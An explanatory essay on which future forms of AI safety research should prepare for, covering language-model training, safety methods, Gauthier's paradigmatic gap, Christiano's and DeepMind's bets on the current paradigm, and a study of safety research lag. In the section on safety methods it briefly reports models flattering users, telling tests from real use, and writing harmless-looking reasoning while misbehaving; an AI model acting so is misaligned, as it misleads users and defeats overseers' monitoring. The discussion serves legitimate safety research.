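# Which future forms of AI safety research should prepare for

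## What a form of AI is and how present safety methods depend on it

AI safety is the field of research that tries to foresee and prevent harm from artificial intelligence, whether accidental, negligent or deliberate. Most of this research concerns the AI of its day, which is now large neural networks that learn from data. In the 1980s, the leading approach was to write facts and rules by hand and have a program reason over them. Machine learning overtook that approach in the 2000s. Another approach may one day overtake neural networks, or people may combine neural networks in ways that make them behave quite differently. The form of an AI system is how people build it, connect it to other systems and use it. Safety methods work better for some forms than others, for reasons that are easiest to see in the life of a single system.

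### One language model, from text to agent

Machine learning replaces hand-written instructions with examples. A developer sets up a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and feeds it examples. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters whenever the output is wrong. In deep learning, the program is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit combines the signals from the previous layer and passes the result on. The parameters are mostly the strengths of the connections between units.

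Olmo 3 is a family of openly available language models from the Allen Institute for AI, with versions of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Its technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), divides training into pretraining, midtraining, an extension to longer texts, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

In pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. If it gave the actual next token probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. The training algorithm calculates how each parameter contributed to the penalty and adjusts the parameter slightly to reduce it. The smaller Olmo was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task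 Complexity* (2026), a paper on what the later stages of training add to a model. Midtraining and the extension to longer texts used another 150 billion tokens. Everything after that used 45 billion, less than one percent of the pretraining total. Yet in these final stages developers turn a text predictor into a model that answers questions and refuses some of them, and they also do much of the safety training.

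Supervised fine-tuning is text prediction again, on selected examples of good answers. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers and shifts the model towards the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts instead of learning to copy a text, and the algorithm makes rewarded behaviour more probable. For Olmo 3, the developers based rewards on results that a computer can check, such as whether the answer to a mathematical problem is correct. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop these models, describes two programs that run during this stage, a generator that produces attempts and a trainer that computes the changes to the parameters. The generator accounts for most of the time and electricity. The developers also discarded problems that the model already solved too often, because it had little left to learn from them. One variant,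 Olmo 3 Think, writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before it answers.

Developers typically alternate between training and testing a model until the results satisfy them, then release it with fixed parameters. This practice is called train-then-deploy. Users can supply new facts in a conversation or connect the model to a database, but neither changes the network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes updates after release, but these are mostly changes to the surrounding software or further rounds of fine-tuning. The developer makes these updates and can test the result again.

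A language model only turns text into more text. To make it act, engineers wrap it in software called scaffolding, which supplies a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser and a program that runs code. The model outputs the name of a tool and an instruction for using it. The scaffolding carries out the instruction, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the task is finished. The combination is an agent, a system that pursues goals, uses tools and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. The same 32 billion numbers can be used in a chatbot or in an agent that edits a company's files.

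### Technique and artefact

*AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes techniques from artefacts to map the kinds of AI that safety researchers had studied. A technique is a method for building AI, such as deep learning, evolutionary search or logical reasoning. An artefact is a kind of system described by what it does, regardless of technique. The chat window and the file-editing agent use the same technique but are different artefacts.

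Hernández-Orallo and colleagues sorted AI techniques into 14 categories and artefacts into ten. Among the artefacts, an agent perceives its environment and acts in it. An estimator, which includes most classifiers, turns an input into an estimate. A dialoguer holds a conversation. A swarm consists of independent units that coordinate by cooperating or competing, and an extender regularly adds to the abilities of another system, usually a person. The artefact categories are based on how a system exchanges information with its surroundings and where it is located, so an agent and a swarm differ mainly in that only the agent has a centre. The researchers concede that some cases are borderline.

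Some safety problems arise only from a particular pairing of the two. For example, a classifier is a program that puts each case into one of several classes. If it is a simple decision tree, it consists of a series of questions about the case (is the person under 21? are there more than three earlier offences?), and anyone can follow the path through the questions to find the reason for a prediction. If it is a deep neural network with the same inputs, it computes its prediction from thousands or millions of weights at once, and no single weight corresponds to a reason.

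Courts in the United States use COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates from more than 130 factors whether a person will be arrested again after release. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) compared COMPAS with a model of three if-then rules that the CORELS algorithm had learned from data, and reported that the two were equally accurate. The CORELS models use only the number of past crimes, age and gender, according to *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017). They are easier to read than COMPAS and less exposed to data-entry errors. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain an error. With 130 independent entries, the share is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 percent. With three, it would be about 3 percent.

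COMPAS is only a loose parallel to large neural networks, because it is opaque as a trade secret, whereas a large neural network is opaque even to the people who built it. Rudin also says that her claim that a model can be legible without losing accuracy holds best for tables of meaningful facts, and she grants that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision. Nobody has a decision tree that does what Olmo 3 does, so for language, safety researchers have to work with the opaque technique.

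With self-driving cars, by contrast, the technique can stay the same while the artefact changes. A car that helps its driver to brake and keep in lane is an extender, and its typical danger is that the driver trusts it too much. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues attribute some accidents before 2020 to people mistaking such cars for agents when they were extenders, a confusion that names like "auto-pilot" encouraged. A car that drives itself is an agent, and a failure to detect a pedestrian is worse there because nobody is at the wheel to correct it. One can also regard the whole traffic system as a swarm, in which every car passes its own tests but problems arise from many cars reacting to each other. Safety engineers who view the system in these different ways will run different tests on what may be the same vehicle.

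### What the safety methods take for granted

Alignment is a system's tendency to use its abilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Oversight means that people, or other AI systems acting for them, judge what a system does and correct it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) distinguishes methods that aim at safety through training and design from methods, such as monitoring, that limit the harm if a system is imperfectly aligned. Present safety work relies mainly on four methods.

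Training on human feedback belongs to the first group. People rate the model's outputs, and reinforcement learning makes highly rated outputs more probable. The method depends on people being able to tell good outputs from bad ones, and on what the model learned carrying over to situations that were not in its training. Neither condition holds reliably. Models trained on ratings tend to flatter the user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a question about prescribing a blood thinner to a 75-year-old with heart, kidney and balance problems, where judging the answer takes medical expertise and even a doctor needs time. Safeguards sometimes fail to carry over when the user switches to a language that was rare in the training data.

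Evaluation before release tests a model for dangerous abilities and bad tendencies while the developer can still withhold it. This method depends on people using the same system that was tested, with the same parameters and comparable tools, and on the system behaving the same way in both settings. A seemingly minor change to the model can break the first condition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which fine-tuning language models to sound warmer made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores barely changed. Since early 2025, it has also become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, so good behaviour under test is weaker evidence than it was.

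After evaluation, a filter, another model or a person monitors the system at work and blocks or escalates what looks dangerous. This works only if dangerous behaviour leaves a trace that the monitor can read early enough for someone to intervene. The chain of thought has been a valuable trace because it often shows a plan before the system acts on it. But this trace is fragile. If developers train a model until its written reasoning looks harmless, the model can learn to write harmless-looking reasoning and misbehave anyway. Human monitors are also slow and tend to trust the machine too much.

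Interpretability researchers look inside the network for patterns that explain its outputs. They assume that they can access its internal numbers, that people can translate its structure into concepts, and that the network has not changed since it was studied. So far their tools need major simplifying assumptions and seldom work as well as plain testing. A more basic problem, raised by Rudin, is that an explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong the other 10 percent, and the user cannot know when it is wrong. She was writing about simplified stand-ins for a model, but partial accounts of a model's internals raise the same doubt.

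Developers address these weaknesses by combining methods, a strategy known as defence-in-depth. This helps to the extent that the methods fail for different reasons. But evaluation and interpretability both rely on a model's parameters staying fixed, so a system that kept changing after release would weaken both at once.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets out five core assumptions behind its plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all mental work. The first is that the current paradigm continues. DeepMind defines that paradigm by three ideas: the scaling of computation and data, learning and search as the mechanisms that turn these into ability, and better algorithms that make both more efficient. Because the paradigm relies on learning and search, DeepMind concludes that developers need an accurate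 oversight signal, that is, a way to tell whether a given action was good or bad. The paper also considers how the assumption could fail. If progress within the paradigm stalls, much of the research loses its relevance, but so do the severe risks it was meant to address. If a different paradigm takes over, many of the plans would no longer be appropriate and DeepMind would have to fundamentally rethink its approach.

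### Three meanings of "beyond current machine learning"

DeepMind meant a new technique that displaces learning and search at scale. This is the most familiar meaning of the phrase, and it underlies the worry about a paradigmatic gap, the possibility that current safety work is tied to a technology that will no longer be in use when the gravest risks arrive. A new technique would disrupt interpretability most, because interpretability tools are designed for particular kinds of network. Tests based only on a system's answers might still work.

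"A new form of AI" can also mean a new kind of system that engineers build with old techniques, such as the language-model agent. An agent uses the same sort of network as a chatbot, but it can act without waiting for a person to follow its advice, so it may delete files before anyone looks. Developers therefore adopted sandboxing, which restricts what an agent can access and is hardly needed for a system confined to conversation.

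Finally, people can connect and use a system in new ways without changing its algorithm. In *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues list properties that matter for safety whatever technique a system uses: whether it runs for long periods without a reset, whether it can modify itself, whether an operator can step in, how closely it is coupled with people and other machines, and whether it is spread over many places. A system that nobody resets has more time to drift from its design, meet conditions its makers did not foresee, and carry out long-term strategies that its operator overlooked. Swarms are considered robust because no single failure stops them, but they are harder to control than a centralised system.

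DeepMind counts tool use and scaffolding as part of the current paradigm and aims for an approach that is robust to changes in them. On its definition, most new artefacts and new uses would not change the paradigm, but they could still make a safety method fail. A network that kept learning after its release would satisfy all three of DeepMind's ideas, but its test results from before the release would describe a system that no longer existed. So even someone confident that the paradigm will last has reason to ask whether safety researchers should study forms of AI that are likely but not yet dominant, when the present ones already give them plenty to do. If they should, they also need a way to predict which forms those will be.

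## Should safety research look past the AI of its day?

The computer scientist Jon Gauthier left a 2018 workshop on AI safety doubting a common justification for using experiments on existing systems to study the dangers of much more powerful future ones. Jan Leike and colleagues, for instance, had built a set of tiny grid worlds in 2017 to test whether a learning algorithm behaved safely. They reasoned that an algorithm that failed in such a simple world was unlikely to be safe in a complicated one. Gauthier did not object to research that fixes practical faults in systems already in use, such as weak protection against tampered training data.

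### Horses, cars and the paradigmatic gap

Gauthier argues that present safety work is useful only if its solutions still apply when dangerous systems arrive. He adds that AI developers share habits in how they build and use their systems, and that these habits may change in the meantime. If they do, a safety problem may disappear along with the technology that caused it, or the problem may remain while its solution stops working because it depended on the old technology. Gauthier calls this danger a paradigmatic gap, and concludes that anyone estimating the value of present safety work must consider how long the present technology is likely to last.

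Gauthier's example was the city horse. New York had more than a hundred thousand horses in the 1890s. Their manure blew about as dust in dry weather and flooded ground-floor flats when it rained, and the flies it attracted helped spread typhoid. Dead horses lay in the streets, because the average horse survived less than three years of work. A planner of the time could have proposed fewer horses, which would have stalled the city's growth, or better ways of removing the waste. But the problem ended only when electric trams and then cars replaced the horses, and these brought exhaust fumes and drunk drivers. Horses and cars both ran people over, but Gauthier pointed out that the remedies of the horse era looked nothing like airbags and stop lights.

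Carting manure out of New York in 1895 was useful because people were catching typhoid that year. The wasted effort would have been designing a disposal system for a twentieth century full of horses. Likewise, Gauthier's argument doesn't count against safety work that helps with present systems, and it is less convincing if present systems become dangerous before anything replaces them. But it does weaken the usual case for starting early, that alignment may take decades to solve, because an early start helps little if researchers spend it on the wrong technology.

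Gauthier listed assumptions of machine learning that he thought might stop being true. He guessed that most would be obsolete within decades, but said this was only an intuition. Later that year, Leike and Victoria Krakovna, both safety researchers at DeepMind, went through the list at a conference in London. They scored each assumption from 1 to 10, once for how much safety work relied on it and once for how likely it was to hold for general AI. They stressed that these were quick judgements.

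| Assumption | What it means | Krakovna and Leike's judgement in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Train-then-deploy | Developers train a system first and release it afterwards | Useful for prototypes, and not hard to generalise from |
| Reinforcement learning | An agent acts and receives some reward signal | Safety work relies on it strongly; general AI without it would be a great surprise |
| Markov decision processes | The next state of the world depends only on the present state and the agent's action | Useful for prototypes, and not hard to generalise from |
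| Stationarity | The source of the data does not change over time | Useful for prototypes, and not hard to generalise from |
| Discrete actions | The agent picks from a list of separate actions | Safety work relies on it strongly, but it may not last |
| Pre-specified actions | The designer fixes in advance what each action does | Unclear; they took it to mean that the agent cannot invent new actions |
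| Gradient-based learning | Training improves the system by many small adjustments | Much safety work does not depend on it |
| Parametric models | A set of adjustable numbers holds what the system has learned | Much safety work does not depend on it |
| Separate tasks | The system optimises a defined task or objective | The two disagreed about how far safety work relies on it |
| Probabilistic inference | Learning and inference work with probabilities | Unclear; they did not know what the alternative would be |

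The assumption that actions are discrete was the only one they considered both important and shaky, and Krakovna expected researchers to find ways to break continuous actions into discrete ones. An audience member added the assumption that an agent can be distinguished from its environment. Krakovna thought that safety work relied heavily on this assumption and that it was moderately likely to hold. Another participant argued that if there are many ways to build general AI, the approaches with the most money and effort behind them will probably succeed.

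Several of these judgements have aged in unexpected ways. A language model chooses each token from a fixed list, so the assumption of discrete actions holds for the most prominent systems of 2026. Krakovna and Leike disagreed over separate tasks because she took the phrase to mean training a system from scratch for each task, while he took it to mean giving the system some objective, which could be as general as maximising human approval. The assumption stopped holding in her sense when developers began to pretrain a single network on text and adapt it to many tasks, but in his sense it almost exactly describes training on human feedback. Their view of train-then-deploy now looks too relaxed. Much of the safety work in 2018 consisted of designing objectives, which can be good or bad whether or not the parameters stay fixed, but developers now rely on interpretability and evaluation before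 release, which do depend on fixed parameters.

Krakovna and Leike also responded to the horse analogy. Someone in the carriage era could have invented brakes, stop lights and seat belts to deal with carriage collisions, and these would all have carried over to cars. Leike suggested imagining super-fast horses and asking what safety measures they would require, which leads to the idea of highways without pedestrians. The exercise would also have produced false alarms, since people might have worried about what high speed does to the human body. Krakovna thought false alarms were worth accepting in order to identify the real concerns early.

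Brakes carry over from carriages to cars because both vehicles have speed and weight to control, whereas manure carts are useful only with horses. A safety method for AI can be judged the same way, by whether the problem it addresses will also exist in later systems. A rule that an agent must ask before it deletes files is closer to the brake, and a tool that reads one type of neural network is closer to the manure cart. However, imagining fast horses would have helped a planner in 1890 only if speed was what changed, and the planner could not have been sure of that.

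### Christiano's case for working on the present form

Two years before Gauthier, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that safety research should concentrate on AI much like what existed at the time. He focused on prosaic AGI, meaning AI that matches human abilities and is built without fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. He thought there was a more than 10 percent chance that people would build it. He had found no convincing argument against the possibility, and learning algorithms with a lot of computation and data had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that required their designers to understand how to think.

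The ten percent figure looks modest now. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what may come after human-level AI, says that many of the largest AI organisations have made human-level AI a concrete target for the next decade. But it also describes a fairly broad consensus that current methods will not get there without additions, such as the ability to keep learning after release. A system with those additions would still be prosaic only if they don't count as new ideas about how intelligence works, and Christiano gave no test for deciding that.

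Christiano also argued that the problem was ready to work on. In 2016, a programmer could already write code that might become superhuman, given enough computing power and a lot of fiddling, but nobody could write code that would make such a system pursue human values. He imagined a company run by reinforcement learning to maximise profit. If the algorithm were strong enough, the company would beat human firms at making cheap widgets, but also at influencing governments and extorting its rivals. He thought that working out how to give such a system human values depended only weakly on details developers would learn later, such as the exact architecture of the network. Having the finished AGI to study might make safety researchers several times more efficient, but it would not take them from having no idea to having a solution.

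If AGI did require new ideas, Christiano still expected much of the work to carry over, because its builders would probably use many of the same techniques and run into the same difficulties. He was more guarded three years later, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (2019). His research was about aligning systems that search over many possible ways of behaving and keep one that works well in practice. If AGI came about in another way, he said, his solution might be "totally useless", or it might share subproblems with the one people needed. He leaned towards the second view, because aligning expert systems, which reason from rules that people have written down, seemed to him to involve much of the same reasoning as aligning systems that learn. He also thought that learning would probably play some part in any powerful AI. These were hunches, and the question of the paradigmatic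 gap depends on whether they are right.

Christiano's other reason was timing. He guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as important if AI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later. He reasoned that alignment work has diminishing returns, so each person adds more if AI arrives sooner and fewer people have worked on the problem. AI that arrives soon is also more likely to be prosaic, since there is less time for anyone to have new ideas. Present work is therefore more likely to apply in the cases where it matters most.

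Some researchers thought that aligning prosaic AGI was impossible. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, because one has to rule out every possible solution. If the pessimists were right, it would be important to establish this early, because people would then have to agree not to build such systems.

Christiano used a calculation to argue against waiting. Suppose that the right approach to alignment depends entirely on some unknown detail of future AI. A researcher who has to choose now will work on the most likely possibility. If its probability is *q*, the researcher's expected impact is *q* times what it would have been had they known the detail. Knowing it in advance would therefore speed up the work by a factor of at most 1/*q*, which is about 1.4 if the probability is 70 percent and 4 if it is 25 percent.

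A reader asked whether the formula should use the least likely possibility instead. Suppose a research community divides its effort among approaches in proportion to their probabilities. Once it learns which possibility is true, it can move everyone to the right approach, whose share of the effort rises from its original probability to 1. If that probability was 5 percent, the speedup is a factor of 20. Christiano answered that he had been thinking of the expected impact of the first unit of effort, which goes to the most likely possibility. An unlucky researcher could have far less impact. The reader accepted this for a single person, but pointed out that a group would still spread its effort over several of the more likely approaches to reduce the risk.

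Both are right about different things. Christiano's bound holds on average and for a small amount of work. We can infer little from it about a whole field, where the tenth team on one approach adds less than the first team on another.

### Google DeepMind's bet on continuation

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, rests on an assumption like Christiano's and defends it at length. It assumes that the current paradigm, learning and search at ever larger scale, will remain the dominant way of making AI more capable for the foreseeable future. DeepMind's motive is partly practical. It thinks developers could plausibly have powerful AI by 2030, so it wants safety measures it can apply at short notice, and it believes it can't design them without some idea of how that AI will work.

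The assumption would fail if progress within the paradigm nearly stopped before AI became severely dangerous. DeepMind makes three claims against this. First, growth in computation, data and algorithmic efficiency has driven past progress. The computation used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024, and the amount needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling halved about every eight months. Second, these inputs can plausibly keep growing at such rates for another five years. DeepMind relies on Sevilla and colleagues, who in 2024 looked for obstacles to a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations in 2030, ten thousand times the computation used to train GPT-4. They considered electricity, chips, data and the minimum time a signal needs to pass through a network, and found that none of these was likely to prevent it. Third, more input will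 keep producing more ability, though DeepMind grants some uncertainty about this.

The assumption would also fail if developers switched to another paradigm, but DeepMind gives three further reasons to doubt that they will. Companies have invested heavily in hardware for the current paradigm and universities have trained a workforce for it, so any new paradigm would start far behind. While the current one keeps producing results, investors have little reason to fund alternatives that are riskier and take longer. DeepMind also knows of no alternative that comes close to the current paradigm. But it acknowledges that a cheaper paradigm becomes more attractive as training becomes more expensive.

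DeepMind's case against a stall rests on measurements that have held up so far. Genewein and colleagues still put the growth in training computation at about fourfold a year. The case against replacement is weaker because it mostly describes advantages that any leading technology has. A stable owner in New York in 1880 could have argued that horses would not be replaced, citing his investments, his trained drivers and the lack of a serious competitor. He would have been right for the next five years, and DeepMind's detailed evidence extends no further ahead than that. DeepMind itself calls its argument "not decisive" because history contains many paradigm shifts. *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, a commentary on the paper, finds the defence of the assumption strong and convincing but recommends more uncertainty than DeepMind shows.

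The bet also shapes which risks DeepMind works on now. For each risk, the company either proposes research or waits for more evidence about the abilities that would cause it. It defers risks that do not seem plausible given the improvements it can foresee, because a mitigation is much easier to design once people know how the dangerous ability arises. For example, the plan covers AI systems that do AI research the way human researchers do, but not systems that edit their own parameters. It also defers the new risks of superintelligence and goal drift, in which a system's aims change as it reasons or learns.

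This policy depends on another of DeepMind's assumptions, that abilities do not jump far ahead of the computation and research that go into them. If that is right, people will see a deferred risk coming. But the assumption does not limit how fast those inputs grow. DeepMind thinks AI may come to automate much of AI research, in which case the inputs could grow very fast and leave little time between the first signs of a risk and the risk itself. DeepMind's answer is to speed up safety research in parallel, which would be hard if safety research trails AI research by as much as five years.

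### Where the paradigm ends

DeepMind's plans depend on the paradigm, but the company gives only two examples of what would count as a different one. One is a system that makes minimal use of learning, like the expert systems of the 1980s. The other is mind uploading, the creation of a working copy of a person's mind in software. Neither was a serious contender in 2025, and almost any other change that AI developers discuss would leave the paradigm intact on DeepMind's definition. For example, a network could keep learning after release, which would violate Gauthier's assumption that models are trained and then deployed. Engineers could also develop a network by evolutionary search, which would violate his assumption of gradient-based learning. Safety methods could therefore lapse, as Gauthier predicts, even if DeepMind is right that the paradigm will last.

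DeepMind's plan is narrower than the assumption behind it. DeepMind says it focuses on abilities that foundation models (large networks trained on broad data) acquire through gradient descent, the method of small adjustments. The network bred by evolution would therefore satisfy the assumption but fall outside the plan.

Genewein and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the 2025 paper, define the current paradigm much more narrowly, as pretraining large transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) on text and other data from people, then fine-tuning them and freezing their parameters. They sort possible changes into evolutions of this paradigm and shifts away from it. They count continual learning, in which a system keeps learning after release, as an evolution, even though their definition of the paradigm includes frozen parameters. Possible shifts include pretraining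 by reinforcement learning, computing with spiking neurons (which imitate the pulses of nerve cells), and explicit representations of a world model (a predictor of what will happen next). Yet they also list robust internal world models among the evolutions.

They call a change an evolution if a large and active research community is already working on it with frontier-scale models. This is a sensible way to sort changes by how predictable they are, but it is of little use to a safety researcher, because a change that thousands of people are working towards can break a test just as thoroughly as one that nobody expects. Some of the change has already happened. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, which used only a small fraction of the training text for Olmo 3, have begun to use as much computation as general pretraining, or more, in frontier models.

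DeepMind has not announced any revision of its assumption. Its safety team wrote in July 2026 that the 2025 paper was still the best place to read its overall vision. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) shows that the team has, if anything, moved closer to the present form of AI. The team used to prefer conceptual approaches that might scale to superintelligence, and it avoided the immediate safety problems of Gemini, Google's family of models, partly because they seemed poor analogies for future risks. It now thinks current models are probably similar enough to the systems that will substantially accelerate AI research for progress on one to carry over to the other. It also wants to be ready in case near-future Gemini models do that research themselves. At the same time, the team is already preparing for models whose reasoning people can no longer read, a change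 that the 2025 definition would place within the paradigm.

Much of the dispute over whether the paradigm will last is therefore about where the current paradigm ends. Gauthier counts some changes as a new paradigm that DeepMind counts as part of the current one. Even with a shared definition, they would still disagree about how much safety work on one form of AI transfers to another. Gauthier granted that the most philosophical parts of safety research would probably transfer, but he was not convinced about the experimental parts. Shah and Farquhar are betting that the experimental parts will transfer too, at least to the next few generations of models.

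### Theory meant for any architecture

If philosophical work transfers best, researchers could do more of it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, long pursued a programme called agent foundations. Its researchers studied idealised agents in the hope of learning what would be true of any powerful reasoner, whatever its design.

One of the model cases for MIRI's researchers was minimax, a procedure for playing games such as chess. The player considers each possible move, assumes that the opponent will make the best reply, and chooses the move with the best outcome. Anyone who understands minimax can explain why a program that follows it made a given move. The researchers wanted a similar account of intelligence in general. They believed that mainstream AI research tended to hide the hard questions. For example, nobody had a full theory of how a reasoner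 should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it has neither proved nor refuted. A developer might train a neural network to predict accurately which statements are true and still understand that question no better.

The institute also wanted theory that outlasts any one design because an AI may one day build another AI, which may build a third, and it considered this a problem to solve now. A safety argument that depends on one architecture would no longer hold after the first step. Christiano told AI Impacts that he left that problem to the successors. He wanted to create something slightly smarter than people that would work with them on the next step, and to leave the next generation in about as good a position as the present one. He also thought there was at least a one-in-three chance that people could work out in advance, on paper, how to align AI like today's, while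 he understood MIRI's figure to be close to zero.

The programme's weakness is that it aimed to be general but was partly a bet on one form of AI. MIRI's researchers wanted theorems about every possible agent, and they also hoped developers would build AI on the principles they discovered, instead of using networks that emerge from a blind search for whatever works. If the details of good reasoning are as messy as biology, as Christiano suspected, there may be no compact theory to find, or a true theory may be of little use for understanding a particular network. The success of deep learning is some evidence for his view, since developers got further by letting systems learn how to reason than by writing the rules themselves.

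MIRI has since moved away from this work. At the start of 2024, it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it considered alignment research of any kind extremely unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe. It had not concluded that general theory was worthless. DeepMind's 2025 plan lists agent foundations, along with formal methods and the science of deep learning, as research worth funding because it could provide more safety over a longer period, but leaves it out of the main programme. Genewein and colleagues go further and recommend seeking a fundamental understanding of superintelligence and its limits that does not depend on any paradigm, because they think true paradigm shifts are nearly impossible to predict. Such theory will help only if it is ready in time and someone can connect it to the system that developers build.

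### Dividing the effort: an illustration

A small calculation shows how much depends on transfer. It is only an illustration, and the numbers in it are not estimates.

Suppose that researchers have a total effort *N* to divide between the current form of AI and one rival. The current form will turn out to be the one that matters with probability *p*, and the rival with probability 1 − *p*. A share *t* of the work on the current form transfers to the rival. Returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of effort adds the same amount of safety. If the researchers spend *x* on the current form, then *x* is what counts if that form prevails. If the rival prevails, what counts is the effort they spent on it plus whatever transfers: (*N* − *x*) + *tx*, or *N* − (1 − *t*)*x*. The expected benefit is

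*p* log *x* + (1 − *p*) log(*N* − (1 − *t*)*x*).

At the best division, moving a little effort either way changes nothing, so the gain on one side equals the loss on the other:

*p*/*x* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*)/(*N* − (1 − *t*)*x*).

This gives *x* = *pN*/(1 − *t*), capped at *N*, because nobody can spend more than everything.

If *p* = 0.7 and nothing transfers, the current form should get 70 percent of the effort. It should get 87.5 percent if a fifth of the work transfers, and all the effort if 30 percent or more transfers. In general, the rival should get no separate work when the share that transfers is at least as large as the rival's probability. So a researcher can agree with Gauthier that a change is quite possible and still agree with Christiano about what to work on now.

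How much is lost by neglecting the rival also depends on the transfer, *t*. Putting all effort into the current form is about as bad as losing 3 percent of the total effort if transfer is 20 percent, and 28 percent if transfer is 5 percent. Whether transfer is very low or modest therefore matters more than the exact odds of a paradigm shift, and nobody has measured transfer.

The calculation omits several things that could change the answer. It ignores the possibility that work on the rival would also help with the current form. If a fifth of that work did, the best share for the current form would fall from 87.5 to 80 percent, because work on the rival would not be entirely wasted if the rival never came. The calculation also leaves out theory that would help in both cases, and it assumes that nobody has done any work yet. If the current form has already had most of the attention, the next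 researcher may do more good on the rival, even when the best overall division favours the current form.

Timing also matters. If a rival form of AI arrives late, researchers will have time to switch to it, which favours working on the current form first. Christiano guesses that safety work is ten times as important if AI comes soon. On that guess, even odds between a current form that arrives soon and a rival that arrives late should be treated like ten-to-one odds in favour of the current form. But switching takes time, and a rival that spreads quickly could become dangerous before safety researchers have learned how it works, so a little early work on such a rival could be very valuable.

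Safety research has leaned heavily towards the current form of AI. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Fifty were about improving human feedback or interpreting neural networks. Two tried to design systems that are safe from the start, and none dealt specifically with the safety of many AI systems interacting. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* points out that most safety-by-design proposals either avoid neural networks or depart from the standard way of training them. Those two papers are therefore the closest in the sample to work on a rival technique. The count leaves out unpublished research and everything outside the three companies. It also doesn't measure how much of the research would transfer to other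 forms of AI, and if enough did, the imbalance would be harmless. Delaney and colleagues expect the companies to continue to have weak incentives to work on safety by design and on interacting systems, and they suggest that other funders could support different research.

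## Does safety research trail AI research

Delaney and colleagues counted what three companies published on safety over two and a half years, but the count is little help in judging whether the work came early or late. Judging that requires following AI research and safety research over decades and comparing when each took up the same subject. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues attempted this in the 2020 study that separated techniques from artefacts, and concluded that safety research runs about five years behind AI research.

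### How the 2020 study counted

The researchers took their techniques from two earlier analyses of keywords in AI publications. For the artefacts, they wanted categories that would outlast current trends, so they used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer a question separately, then see the others' answers and revise their own over several rounds. This makes it harder for one confident person to decide the result. People from several disciplines each listed kinds of AI system that overlapped as little as possible, with examples. The group revised the lists until they nearly agreed, then clustered the entries into ten artefacts. For the safety issues, the researchers collected key terms from surveys, blogs and events in the field and grouped those too.

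| What they sorted | Categories |
|---|---|
| 14 groups of techniques | Cognitive approaches; declarative machine learning (such as decision trees); evolutionary and nature-inspired methods; general machine learning; heuristics and combinatorial optimisation; information retrieval; knowledge representation and reasoning; multi-agent systems and game theory; natural language processing; neural networks; parametric machine learning (such as support vector machines); planning and scheduling; probabilistic and Bayesian approaches; reinforcement learning |
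| 10 artefacts | Agent; estimator; dialoguer; swarm; extender; provider (answers requests in a fixed format, such as a translation service); creator (makes new things, such as images of faces); extractor (finds things in a store of knowledge, such as an expert system or search engine); optimiser (finds the best combination under constraints, such as a train timetable); organism (lives off its surroundings and reproduces, such as a computer worm) |
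| 22 safety issues | Adversarial attacks; AI race and power; authenticity and obfuscation; autonomous weapons; confinement (keeping a system within its assigned limits); corrigibility and interruptibility (whether people can correct or stop it); dependency; interpretability; malicious use; manipulation; misuse and negligence; moral dilemmas; moral perception and machine rights; privacy and integrity; problem shift (coping with unfamiliar conditions); reliability and robustness; reward problems; safe exploration and side effects; scalable supervision; self-modification; specification and value alignment; trust, transparency and accountability |

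The documents came from AI Topics, an archive run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Of its roughly 111,000 documents, about 11,000 were research and the rest were mostly media coverage. The researchers listed words that indicated each category, such as "perceptron" and "deep learning" for neural networks, and "classifier" and "object recognition" for estimators. They searched titles, abstracts and metadata for these words and calculated each category's share of the research in each year from 1970 to 2017. They then smoothed the curves with a moving average, which replaces each year's value with the mean of several neighbouring years.

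To get the safety curves, they repeated the procedure on documents that contained at least one of more than 100 safety-related words. About 21,000 documents did, but only about 1,500 of these were research papers.

### A delay of about five years

Extractors, the type of artefact that includes expert systems, dominated AI research in the late 1980s, with about half of all mentions. They became prominent in safety research only in the early 1990s, when they made up more than three quarters of it. Agents became prominent in AI research in the late 1990s and peaked in safety research in the early 2000s. Techniques followed a similar pattern. Knowledge representation and reasoning, the technique behind expert systems, peaked in AI research in the mid-1980s and in safety research in the early 1990s. Planning and scheduling peaked in AI research in the late 1990s and in safety research a few years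 later.

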